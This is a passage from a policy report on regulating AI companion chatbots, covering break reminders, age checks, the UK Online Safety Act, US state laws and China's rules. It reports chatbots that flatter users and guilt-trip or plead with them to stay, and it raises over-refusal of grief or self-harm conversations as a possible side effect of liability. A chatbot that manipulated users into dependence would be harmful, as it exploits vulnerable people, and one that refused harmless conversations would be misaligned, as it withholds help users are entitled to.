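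Break reminders will probably survive in a form that has little effect on use. Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions* surveys state laws and explains that California requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours. Character.AI's users averaged two hours a day at most, so the typical user would never see a three-hour reminder. A company that now interrupts after one hour could move to three and still comply. A company that charges a flat subscription has less reason to do so, because long sessions cost it money.

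*Sexual-content limits* are likely to last for minors because few companies want to publicly defend offering them sexual content. Limits for adults have perhaps a 30% chance of staying as strict as they are now. Adults will pay for this content, some rivals offer it, and Replika has already restored it for customers once after removing it. OpenAI shelved its plan for adult erotica but could revive it without breaking a promise.

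*Age assurance* is likely to stay because laws and other safeguards depend on it, but it may not work. A strict check loses adults who don't want to show a driving licence, and it identifies children whom the company must then restrict, so companies have a reason to prefer a check that looks serious but misses many teenagers. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, regards age verification as an ineffective idea borrowed from social media and prefers parental controls and industry standards. If most companies caught the test accounts in the table, that would be good evidence against both Ambrose's view and the forecast.

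*Limits on minors' open-ended chat* shrink a company's audience, and only outside pressure makes that worthwhile. The main uncertainty is Character.AI's sale. If the court makes the limit a condition of the sale, the 65% estimate is too low for that company. The figure for reducing harm is lower because teenagers can instead use Stories, claim to be 18 or talk to a general assistant.

*Limits on sycophancy and emotional pressure* do badly on almost every question. The independent tests of farewells and flattery from 2025 and 2026 found these problems in most of the products they covered. Fathom's *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots* notes that researchers have no agreed measure of emotional dependency, so nobody can say what level is normal or when a company's product has exceeded it.

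A promise to give up clingy and threatening replies may hold better than the rest of this safeguard. A company would lose little by keeping it, so it has perhaps an even chance of lasting. Legal pressure will also increase on January 1, 2027, when laws in Connecticut and Washington begin to restrict excessive praise, as well as simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. Protzmann notes that most of the new state laws give minors the strongest protection. A regulator will still have to show that praise was excessive, which will be harder than showing that a helpline number was missing.

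These forecasts suggest that safeguards that block or interrupt something will last longest. Fraser and colleagues call these "locks and blocks", which they distinguish from measures that address a user's unhealthy relationship with a chatbot. If the forecasts are right, companies left to themselves will get better at handling emergencies but remain poor at preventing users from gradually becoming dependent.

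Companies' own claims aren't enough to show whether safeguards will hold. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the group's assessments had consistently found risks that platforms had missed or given low priority. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter rules, so the best evidence would come from tests with published scripts that others can repeat.

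### The BBB National Programs initiative

BBB National Programs, which runs the US code for food advertising to children, is trying to build a code for chatbots. Engle announced the project in late 2025 in *AI Chatbot Companions*, on behalf of the organization's charitable foundation, the Center for Industry Self-Regulation. She argued that measures by individual companies "are not enough", because children can evade parental controls, open new accounts or switch apps. A shared code would help with switching if the apps children switch to had also joined.

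In the plan's first phase, companies and experts would agree on safeguards for chatbots that children and teenagers use. They would list harms and risky chatbot behaviour, set standards for how a chatbot should behave, and design tests that measure how often harm occurs. In the second phase, the Center would publish the safeguards, ask companies to adopt them, and set up a third-party system to hold those companies to account.

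The emphasis on measuring harm is promising. Responsible Care prescribed procedures but let companies choose what results to aim for. A standard based on test results could show whether a chatbot had become safer and give outsiders some of the agreed measures they now lack.

The intended participants include chatbot developers, consumer brands, games and streaming companies, child psychologists, and groups representing industry, consumers and young people. But in May 2026 Engle and colleagues still described both phases as proposals and listed only types of participant. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation was using its *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative* page to invite companies to fill in a form and arrange a phone call. Protzmann, who leads the project, has since described the state laws in detail and offered to help companies prepare for them, without announcing a code.

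Whether the safeguards hold now depends on the accountability system. A chatbot code could resemble either of two schemes of very different strength described in BBB National Programs' *Emerging Programs and Initiatives*. One, on teenagers' privacy, gives businesses a list of risks and considerations. The other, for the debt-buying industry, audits certified companies and refers any failures to a committee that requires the companies to correct them.

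Penalties will be difficult to impose. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. The food code therefore refers persistent offenders to the FTC, but that threat may not worry a chatbot company much. Atleson, a lawyer who presented alongside Engle, said the agency's study of chatbots probably meant no enforcement soon, and that its leaders had repeatedly said it would not be an AI regulator. However, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the study as a necessary step before enforcement, according to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *From Protecting Kids Online to Regulating AI Companions*. For now, state attorneys general look like a more credible threat, so the companion code could name them as the recipients of unresolved cases.

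The timing fits the theory that industries regulate themselves to prevent legislation. Engle presented the project as a way to act without waiting for legislators, and its first phase includes educating the people who are drafting bills. But several states have already acted, and companies may now want a common standard mainly because it is simpler than following each state's rules. That motive could last longer than the fear of a new law.

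The most likely result by the end of 2027 is that well-known brands will have endorsed a published set of principles, few specialist companion apps will have joined them, and no member will have faced a public ruling against it. This too is an inference, and it would be proved wrong if all three of these things happened: the companies that account for most of the hours teenagers spend with companions signed, test results were published for each company by name, and at least one ruling made a member change its product.

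## Put a duty of care behind the safeguard

A statutory duty of care applies to every company the statute covers, whereas a voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it. The duty also applies before anyone is hurt.

### How the duty works

1. The company assesses the risk. It works out whom its product could harm, how badly and how likely that is, and does so again before any significant change.

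2. It chooses measures in proportion to that risk.

3. It keeps a written record of the assessment and the measures.

4. It answers to a regulator, which can demand the records, order changes and impose fines.

Courts have long applied a different duty of care in negligence law. An injured person sues, and the court decides whether the company failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. A regulator enforcing a statutory duty can fine a company for never having assessed a risk, even if nobody was harmed. When someone was harmed, they normally get none of the money. A country can have both duties. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero that judges create a duty of care for AI companies through product liability law.

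The leading statutory example is Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces. Its duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and its duties to protect children in July 2025 (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for the House of Commons). Ofcom also publishes codes of practice listing measures companies can take to comply.

The Act imposes several narrow duties rather than one general duty to keep users safe, and most of them are tied to kinds of content. Companies must protect everyone from illegal content, and children from material such as posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Neither category includes emotional dependence on a chatbot.

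### Which companions the Act covers

Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines, so a companion's coverage depends on whether it resembles one of them. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) sets out the test, which the table applies to four kinds of product.

| Product | Covered in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| An app where users publish characters or share chats with other users | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
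| An assistant that searches several websites to answer questions | Yes, as a search service |
| A companion that generates pornographic images, video or audio | Yes, and it must use highly effective age assurance |
| A private companion with no sharing, no web search and no pornography | No |

The last row describes many products made only for companionship. Apps like Replika may fall outside the Act for this reason, according to the law firm CMS. Written erotic roleplay isn't on Ofcom's list of pornographic material, so a text-only app could offer it and stay outside the Act. In November 2025 Ofcom admitted that even general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area, according to MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*.

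The features that bring an app under the Act have little to do with the risk of companionship. If Wren, the invented companion company, let users share their favourite conversations, the Act would cover it. Wren could then escape the Act by removing the sharing button, without changing anything about users' private conversations.

The gap affects many children. In November 2026, Ofcom reported that eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults. It published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, the same day.

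### Proposals to extend it

In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers do that by regulation and requires them to report on progress by December 31, 2026, unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament.

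On December 8 the government began consulting on how to use the power, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to bring regulations to Parliament later that year. Companies newly covered would have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. The maximum fine would be £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

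These regulations could make Wren answerable if its chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, because that is illegal, but not if a user became dependent on the chatbot. The power to make them covers only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services for certain serious offences, and it doesn't let ministers change the Act's definition of harm.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gives ministers separate powers to protect children. In June they said they would bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content, and stop other chatbots from offering children sexual roleplay (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Growing up in the online world*, 2026). The minister, Liz Kendall, spoke of "sexual or romantic role-play", but CMS (2026) points out that the official statement refers only to features designed for "sexually explicit interaction". Only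 Kendall's wording would cover a chatbot that plays a 15-year-old's boyfriend without being sexually explicit.

In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised further action on chatbots and said it would introduce the remaining regulations within a year. The statutory deadline, as Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* describes it, seems to apply only to the first regulations under the Act. Those will cover social media, so ministers could regulate chatbots later than promised without breaking the law.

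### What Ofcom has enforced

Ofcom opened two investigations involving chatbots in January 2026, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. One concerns whether Novi Ltd, which runs the companion service Joi.com, has age checks good enough to keep children away from pornography. In late 2025 the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and let Novi respond. We know of no published decision in the case.

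The Novi case tests compliance with a specific rule on age checks, so its outcome will provide little evidence about a duty of care. Ofcom can decide it without considering whether the company weighed the risks of the relationships it sells.

The other investigation concerns X, the social network on which people used the Grok chatbot to make and share sexualised images of real people. Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok app in the same way, because the Act covered only the version built into the social network.

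The clearest result comes from a pornography site. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined its owner £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for failing to answer a legally binding request for information. The site put age checks in place. The fines total about 4% of the £18 million limit, and a large company might see that amount as a cost of doing business. But when a regulator gets a company to change its product, the company also stops gaining from breaking the rule. The maximum fine is severe for a small company. If Wren had qualifying revenue of £20 million a year, 10% of it would be only £2 million, so the £18 million limit would apply, and a maximum fine would take nine-tenths of a year's revenue.

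We can't tell from one site's compliance whether children are seeing less harmful material. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) cites an Ofcom review which found that the share of UK children who encountered harmful content did not change significantly in the first nine months of the child-safety duties. The law requires Ofcom to publish a review of such content at least every three years, and the first was its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026).

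That result is disappointing but hard to interpret. A child who used to see ten harmful posts a week and now sees one still counts as having encountered harmful content. Nine months is also a short time, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the Act. There is no comparable measurement for AI companions.

### Australia and the United States

Australia's government announced in November 2024 that it would legislate for a digital duty of care, which would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In principle, that harm could include dependence, which Australia's existing industry codes largely leave out. An independent review published in February 2025 recommended such a duty, with fines of up to A$50 million or 5% of global turnover. The government consulted on the details in late 2025 but had not introduced a bill by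 the end of the year.

In the US, the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features to prevent and reduce listed harms to minors, including anxiety, depression and compulsive use. Compulsive use is closer to dependence than anything in the British Act. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. That December, House Republicans introduced a version without the duty of care.

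The Senate bill has much the same scope problem as the British Act. It covers games, messaging apps, video streaming and platforms that mainly host what users post, and a private chatbot fits none of these well. Either proposal may have advanced during 2026, and its current status can be found in the legislature's own record.

### A worked example: the warmer model

Suppose Wren is subject to a general duty of care that covers dependence. It has five million users and has identified 400,000 of them as under 18. Its engineers have built a warmer model, which remembers more about each user and expresses more affection. Wren writes a short assessment before testing the model for eight weeks, because the test itself exposes people to the risk of dependence.

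In the test, the share of users still active after eight weeks rises from 60% to 64%. Wren also surveys users about dependence, asking whether they have tried to cut down and failed. The share who say yes rises from 3% to 4% among adults and from 5% to 9% among minors.

Wren must assess harm as well as retention. Across all its users, the warmer model would keep about 200,000 more people and lead about 62,000 more to report failed attempts to cut down. Minors make up 8% of users but 16,000, or 26%, of those extra cases. Wren must also consider the uncertainty in these estimates. If it surveyed 1,000 minors in each group, the true number of extra cases among minors could plausibly be from 7,000 to 25,000.

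The risk assessment should also cover withdrawing the model later. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less warm, users felt a loss that Fraser and colleagues call a secondary harm. Launching a feature as an experiment is therefore risky if people grow attached to it.

*What Wren must decide.* It tests a milder version on adults as well, and compares four options.

| Option | More users kept | More users who fail to cut down |
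|---|---|---|
| Release the warmer model to everyone | 200,000 | 62,000 |
| Release it to adults only | 184,000 | 46,000 |
| Release the milder version to adults only | 138,000 | 14,000 |
| Keep the old model | 0 | 0 |

The milder version keeps three-quarters of the gain from releasing the full version to adults, with less than a third of the extra cases. Wren needed a test to know this, because a moderate level of warmth produced the most attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

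The duty would make the first option very hard to defend, but Wren would still have to choose among the others. Some of the 138,000 people may stay because the chatbot does them good, and Wren can't tell how many from the retention figure. Wren could reasonably choose the milder version, but would also have to deal with minors who have registered as adults, perhaps by switching any account that looks like a teenager's back to the old model.

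Wren must document the survey results as well as the retention figures, any objections from staff, the options it rejected and its reasons, and the name of the person who made the decision. The record should also set a limit in advance. For example, Wren could commit to reducing the model's warmth gradually, with notice to users, if the share of adults who fail to cut down passes 3.6%.

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 shows why a written record matters. A duty of care might not have changed the decision to release it, but the company would have had to write down why good A/B results outweighed the expert testers' doubts, knowing that a regulator could read the explanation.

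The current British Act would require Wren to do very little of this. If its app is private, the Act doesn't apply. If the Act covers the app, Wren's main duties towards adults concern illegal content. For children, the Act requires companies to assess features that affect how much children use a service, such as autoplay, but only for how those features affect the risk from harmful content.

### The case for a duty

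A duty of care can apply to a product that lawmakers had never heard of. In October 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it, and Parliament did not have to pass a rule about Instants first (Ofcom, 2026). A companion company that replaced text chat with an always-on voice would likewise have to assess the change, even if every existing rule referred to messages.

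Fraser and colleagues argue that a duty should also cover harms that can develop over months of private conversation in which each message looks harmless, such as dependence and the reinforcement of false beliefs. They want an open-ended duty that goes beyond managing a fixed list of risks and takes account of a company's power over people who are attached to its product. Such a duty would be much broader than the British Act, so we can't use Ofcom's results to judge whether it would work.

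The strongest argument for a duty of care may be access to evidence. Outsiders might need thousands of test conversations to detect a small increase in flattery, but the company may have already measured it. A regulator that can demand A/B test records would learn of a breach sooner, making it less profitable for a company to break a promise that rivals can't check.

### The case against

A duty to prevent excessive dependence is vague, and a company can't easily obey it when researchers have no agreed way to measure dependence. Small companies may have to pay lawyers to guess what the regulator wants. Guidance would help, and so would requiring every company to ask its users the same few questions, but a regulator would still have to decide how much dependence is excessive.

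The regulator needs people able to challenge each assessment, and the market contains many small apps, some based abroad. Harm is also hard to find because the conversations are private. Fraser and colleagues note that inquests rarely record whether a person who died had been talking to a chatbot. A section of the Crime and Policing Act, mostly not yet in force, could help with the worst cases. It would require coroners in England and Wales to notify Ofcom of most deaths of children aged 5 to 17 within five working days, so that Ofcom can order companies to preserve data about the child's internet use. For harm short of death, the regulator would probably have to concentrate on the largest companies and inspect a random sample of the rest.

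A company that fears a fine may block more than it needs to. Its chatbot might refuse to discuss grief or past self-harm with someone who wants to talk about them. American civil liberties groups have similarly warned that the Kids Online Safety Act would lead platforms to remove lawful material that helps teenagers. We know of no study that has measured this effect in AI companions. A regulator could guard against it by requiring companies to test how often their chatbots refuse harmless conversations and to report the result alongside safeguard failures.

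A duty of care can become paperwork because companies want certainty and regulators write codes to provide it. Under the British Act, a company that takes the measures in Ofcom's codes counts as complying with the safety duties those measures address. Suppose a future code for companions recommended a break reminder and a helpline number. Wren could provide both, release its warmest model to everyone and still be treated as having met the duty to reduce risk. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code had a similar weakness.

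The British Act partly addresses this, because a company that follows a code must still assess its risks. But the assessment achieves little if the company can ignore the problems it finds and still comply. A better code would set a target, such as no rise in the share of users who try to cut down and fail, and would let the regulator demand more from a company that followed every step but missed the target.

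Codes also change slowly. In June 2025, Ofcom first published the plans behind its *Statement* (2025) on additional safety measures. Amendments to its codes, apparently based on those plans, reached the minister more than 16 months later, on November 16, 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). If companies can comply with the law just by following the code, the law can adapt to new designs only as fast as the regulator rewrites the code.

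## Write the safeguard into a design code

If Wren has promised a break reminder, a design code can require it from Wren, Finch and every app that promised nothing, so no company can lawfully gain by dropping it first. But companies only have to build what the code describes, so careless wording can turn a useful promise into a requirement that has no effect.

A drafter has to settle five things.

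1. *Which products the rule covers.* A rule for "companion apps" could miss the general assistant that a teenager confides in every night.

2. *When the company must know a user's age.* If the rule applies only to users the company knows are minors, the company does better not to ask. The alternative is to require an age check, or to protect everyone whose age the company hasn't established.

3. *What the feature is.* For a reminder, this includes when it appears, how long it stays on screen, whether voice calls count and who can switch it off.

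4. *How to measure compliance.* The rule can ask whether the feature exists, whether the company made a reasonable effort, or whether the feature achieved a stated result.

5. *Who enforces it.* A regulator, an attorney general or an injured user could do so, and each needs some way to learn of a breach.

### The UK Children's Code

Britain's Children's Code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, became a model for other countries. California based its own design code on it, according to Courthouse News' *Internet trade group wins new injunction against California's kids privacy law* (2025). The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the code and gave companies until September 2021 to conform. Its 15 standards apply to online services that children are likely to use. They include high-privacy settings by default and a ban on nudging children to weaken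 them. The regulator and the courts must take the code into account when they apply data protection law, though ignoring a standard isn't an offence in itself.

Large platforms changed several defaults in the weeks before the deadline. YouTube turned off autoplay and turned on break reminders for users under 18. Instagram made new accounts for younger teenagers private, and TikTok stopped sending notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 p.m.

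The timing suggests that the code had some influence. But US legislators were pressing the same companies at the time, and the companies made many of the changes in several countries at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. The changes are also better evidence that a code can alter default settings than that children benefited. A teenager could turn autoplay back on, and the new defaults didn't apply to a child who had registered as an adult.

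The code rests on data protection law, so it can apply to a private chatbot that falls outside the Online Safety Act. In 2023 the regulator threatened action against Snapchat for failing to adequately assess the privacy risks that its chatbot, My AI, posed to teenagers. Snapchat promised a thorough assessment, according to Rogers (2026). But the regulator was concerned with how children's data was used, and a chatbot that handles data lawfully can still make a child dependent on it.

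### Twelve American states

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on AI companions. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal messages and referring the user to help. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot does if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral.

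The states differ more in how they protect minors. Most require "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for frequent use, but only if a company knows, or should know, that a user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require some companies to estimate users' ages. Connecticut instead forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. This test is demanding because a user who pushes hard enough can get a language model to have almost any conversation.

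### California's second attempt

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. For users a company knew were minors, it required a break reminder every three hours and reasonable measures against sexual "visual material" and direct suggestions that the minor have sex, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). The limit on sexual content therefore left out much written roleplay.

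Within a year, the state replaced these rules with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which became law on September 10, 2026. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, children are limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, and long-term memory and push notifications are off. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

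Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest, flattering a child excessively, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. These requirements cover much of the behavior De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, but they protect only children.

SB 1119 deletes the three-hour reminder when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its own time limits and reminders don't start until July 1. As the act is worded, California will require no break reminder for those six months.

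A company that identifies and excludes minors escapes most of the new duties, but it must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). This gives Character.AI's buyer a commercial reason to keep the under-18 limit, because reopening the chats to minors would require risk assessments, parental controls and time limits.

The maximum penalties could outweigh what a company gains by dropping a safeguard. A prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If Wren had 40,000 users under 18 in California, the maximum for negligence would be $200 million. Even with a 6% chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be $12 million, three times what Wren could gain by dropping its reminder in the earlier game. However, a court could award far less than the maximum.

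Detection is the weaker part. Large companies must have an independent child-safety audit by 2029 and then every two years. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character.AI earned just over $30 million a year, so the exemption will probably cover most specialist companion apps. The exemption addresses some complaints about cost. *SB 1119*, from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that a startup group had objected that the bill would place disproportionate costs on small companies.

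### New York bans behaviours outright

New York's first companion law, covering crisis referrals and disclosure, took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. Its second, signed on October 28, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that a company can't offer unless it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. These include flattery, personal opinions, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the chatbot has a relationship with the user. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

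New York's law contains fewer qualifications than California's, which could make some chatbots less safe. It prohibits a chatbot from using what a minor said about their mental health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, this would stop a chatbot from considering a suicidal message the child sent the day before. California's memory rule exempts information needed for the child's safety. New York also bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions, which might include asking a withdrawn teenager whether something is wrong. The state's attorney general could clarify both points through regulations.

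### The laws side by side

China's national rules took effect on July 15, 2026. The table compares them with the California and New York laws, based on Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | New York's two laws | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027; most duties July 1, 2027 | November 5, 2025; rules for minors January 1, 2027 | July 15, 2026 |
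| Crisis protocol | Helpline referral for all users | Also a parental notice or direct helpline access if a child is in imminent danger | Detect and respond to suicidal messages from all users | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Disclosure that it is AI | When a user could be misled; always for known minors | Repeated notices to children | Reminders to all users | All users |
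| Breaks | Reminder every three hours for known minors, until the end of 2026 | One hour per session and two hours a day for children, by default | None | Reminder after two hours, all ages |
| Manipulative engagement | No general rule | Reasonable measures, for children | Ban on listed behaviours, for minors | Ban on inducing dependence, all ages |
| When protection for minors applies | When the company knows | Unless the company determines the user is an adult | Unless an approved check shows the user is an adult | Minor mode; no virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14 |
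| Reporting | Annual crisis report from July 2027 | Audits for large companies from 2029 | No regular report in the 2026 law | Safety assessments filed with regulators |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation | Yes, for a child who suffers actual harm | No; the attorney general enforces | Mainly enforced by regulators |

SB 1119 is stricter than SB 243 in most respects, but it limits some private lawsuits. Under SB 243, an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation without proving a larger loss. A child suing over SB 1119's new protections must prove actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

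### Australia and China

In Australia, industry bodies write the codes, but once the eSafety Commissioner registers one, companies must follow it whether or not they helped write it. Codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services, among others, to keep children away from pornography and material that encourages self-harm, and to check ages where the risk is high. This form of co-regulation gives the codes a legal force that the American alcohol and food codes lack.

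The Commissioner can also demand information. In late 2025 she ordered four companion providers, including Character.AI, to explain how they protected children. That power helps with the problem of private conversations, because a company that refuses to answer risks fines of up to A$825,000 a day.

China is the only one of these jurisdictions to regulate dependence among adults directly. Providers can't "excessively cater" to users in ways that create emotional dependence, and must display a warning if they detect such dependence. Providers must also file a safety assessment at launch, after major changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check this assessment before listing an app, a gatekeeping role that Apple and Google have mostly not taken on.

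The two largest Chinese chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, shut down user-made companions around the deadline, with ten days' notice. Some users lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed its users to another of its apps, Maoxiang, and many smaller apps kept running. Nobody seems to have counted how many people moved, so we can't say whether the rules reduced dependence or shifted it to other apps. The rules don't clearly define "sustained emotional interaction", and companies responded by removing whatever looked most like a companion and leaving their general assistants unchanged.

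### A reminder that changes almost nothing

A company can easily comply with a feature rule such as SB 243's three-hour reminder. Suppose 100,000 teenagers each have one session on Wren's app on an ordinary day.

| Length of session | Teenagers | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Under one hour | 70,000 | 20 |
| One to two hours | 20,000 | 80 |
| Two to three hours | 8,000 | 140 |
| Over three hours | 2,000 | 220 |

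Together they spend 76,000 hours. The reminder reaches only 2,000 users, and if one in ten stops when it appears, Wren loses 133 hours, or less than 0.2% of the total. Moving the reminder earlier helps, but a stricter rule can still do much less than it appears to.

| Rule | Fall in total time |
|---|---|
| Reminder at three hours; one in ten stops | 0.2% |
| Reminder at two hours, as in China; one in ten stops | 0.8% |
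| Reminder at one hour; one in ten stops | 3.0% |
| SB 1119's limits; everyone starts a new session after the first hour | 7.9% |
| SB 1119's limits; nobody starts a new session | 29.8% |

The last two rows differ so much because SB 1119 doesn't define how long a break must be before a new session can begin. If one minute is enough, the hourly limit is little more than a reminder, and only the two-hour daily limit reduces use. The daily limit also applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches it on one company's app can switch to another's, as gamblers can with British deposit limits.

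Requiring an earlier reminder wouldn't be enough by itself, and a better rule would specify a result. Wren could display the reminder at one hour in small grey text that only one teenager in a hundred obeys, and total time would fall by only 0.3%.

1. The company interrupts a minor after 60 minutes of use in any two-hour period. Voice calls, games and all its other companion products count towards the 60 minutes.

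2. Twice a year, it compares randomly chosen minors who get the reminder with a small group who temporarily don't.

3. The reminder must reduce the time that minors spend past their first hour each day by at least 15%. The company must also ask both groups whether they stayed longer than they wanted to.

4. If the reminder misses the target, the company has 60 days to improve it. If it misses again, the company must replace the reminder with a 15-minute pause.

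5. The company publishes the results and gives the attorney general the underlying data on request.

The one-hour reminder that one teenager in ten obeys would miss the 15% target, because it cuts the time past the first hour by only 10%. If Wren redesigned it so that one in five stopped, it would meet the target, and total use would fall by 6%. The 15% figure is only an illustration, and a regulator should set the real target after seeing what well-designed reminders can achieve.

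Under this version, a company could pass the test by making the app more compelling for the group without the reminder, so a regulator should also watch whether total use is rising. The law would have to allow the company to withhold the reminder from some minors during the test. The rule includes the survey question because less time isn't always better for a child.

Small companies would struggle to run the test because they have too few teenage users to get a precise result. With 8,000 teenagers in each group, a true reduction of 20% would usually be measured as between 13% and 27%. With 400 in each group, the result could plausibly be anything from a 51% reduction to an 11% increase. A rule could let small companies skip the test and use the fixed pause instead.

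### Rules that age and definitions that miss

Opponents argue that technology changes faster than statutes. California had to replace its rules for minors after a single year, and a limit on "visual material" did not cover text roleplay even on the day it took effect. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring results instead of specifying what appears on screen, and by letting a regulator update the details. New York's law, for example, lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship. An open-ended duty of care can cover what the specific rules miss.

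General assistants are harder to define. Most of the twelve state laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over time. California's definition covers any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which Eichen and Leong think is likely to include some general-purpose products. New York's new law covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, apart from narrow tools such as customer service bots.

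The Business Council of New York State argued that a definition this broad would effectively ban minors from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That overstates the effect, since a company could offer teenagers a version without the twelve features. But a ban on "personal opinions" could make an assistant refuse to say which of two essays is better. A drafter could cover every chatbot and restrict only the behaviour that creates the risk, such as pleading with a user to stay, which would require little change to assistants that never do this.

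### The privacy cost of checking ages

Age checks can require adults to hand over a face scan or identity document before they discuss something private. California tries to limit this by using age signals from phones and computers. The operating system collects the user's age when someone sets up an account, and sends the app only an age range: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. This exposes less information than sending a driving licence to every app. But if a child's phone has a false age on it, every app that relies on the signal will get the child's age wrong.

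People who use a chatbot in a web browser may need another age check. California's draft regulations allow facial analysis, identity documents and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. They do not accept a user's own statement of age.

LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York requires companies to offer more than one method of checking a user's age and to delete the information immediately afterwards. Deletion protects users, but it makes it harder for a regulator to check later whether the company judged ages correctly. Test accounts can provide some of the missing evidence without requiring companies to keep anyone's documents.

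In California, a company can avoid age checks altogether by giving everyone the protections for children. Few companion app companies will want to do this, because it would limit paying adults to two hours a day, and a company can lift the limit only for users it actually knows are adults. The option is practical mainly for products that people rarely use for long periods.

### First Amendment challenges

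The US Constitution's First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and technology companies have used it to block several design rules. Most of these cases concern social media, but they are the best available guide because no court appears to have ruled yet on whether the new companion laws are constitutional.

The longest dispute is over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect, and a district court blocked all of it in 2023. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted most of that order but kept the block on a requirement that companies report and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. The district court blocked the whole law again in March 2025.

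On March 12, 2026, the appeals court lifted most of the block a second time. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that a challenger who attacks a whole law must show how it applies across all the businesses it covers, and that NetChoice hadn't done so. The court also lifted the block on age estimation, partly because a business could avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the children's protections. SB 1119 offers companion companies a similar choice.

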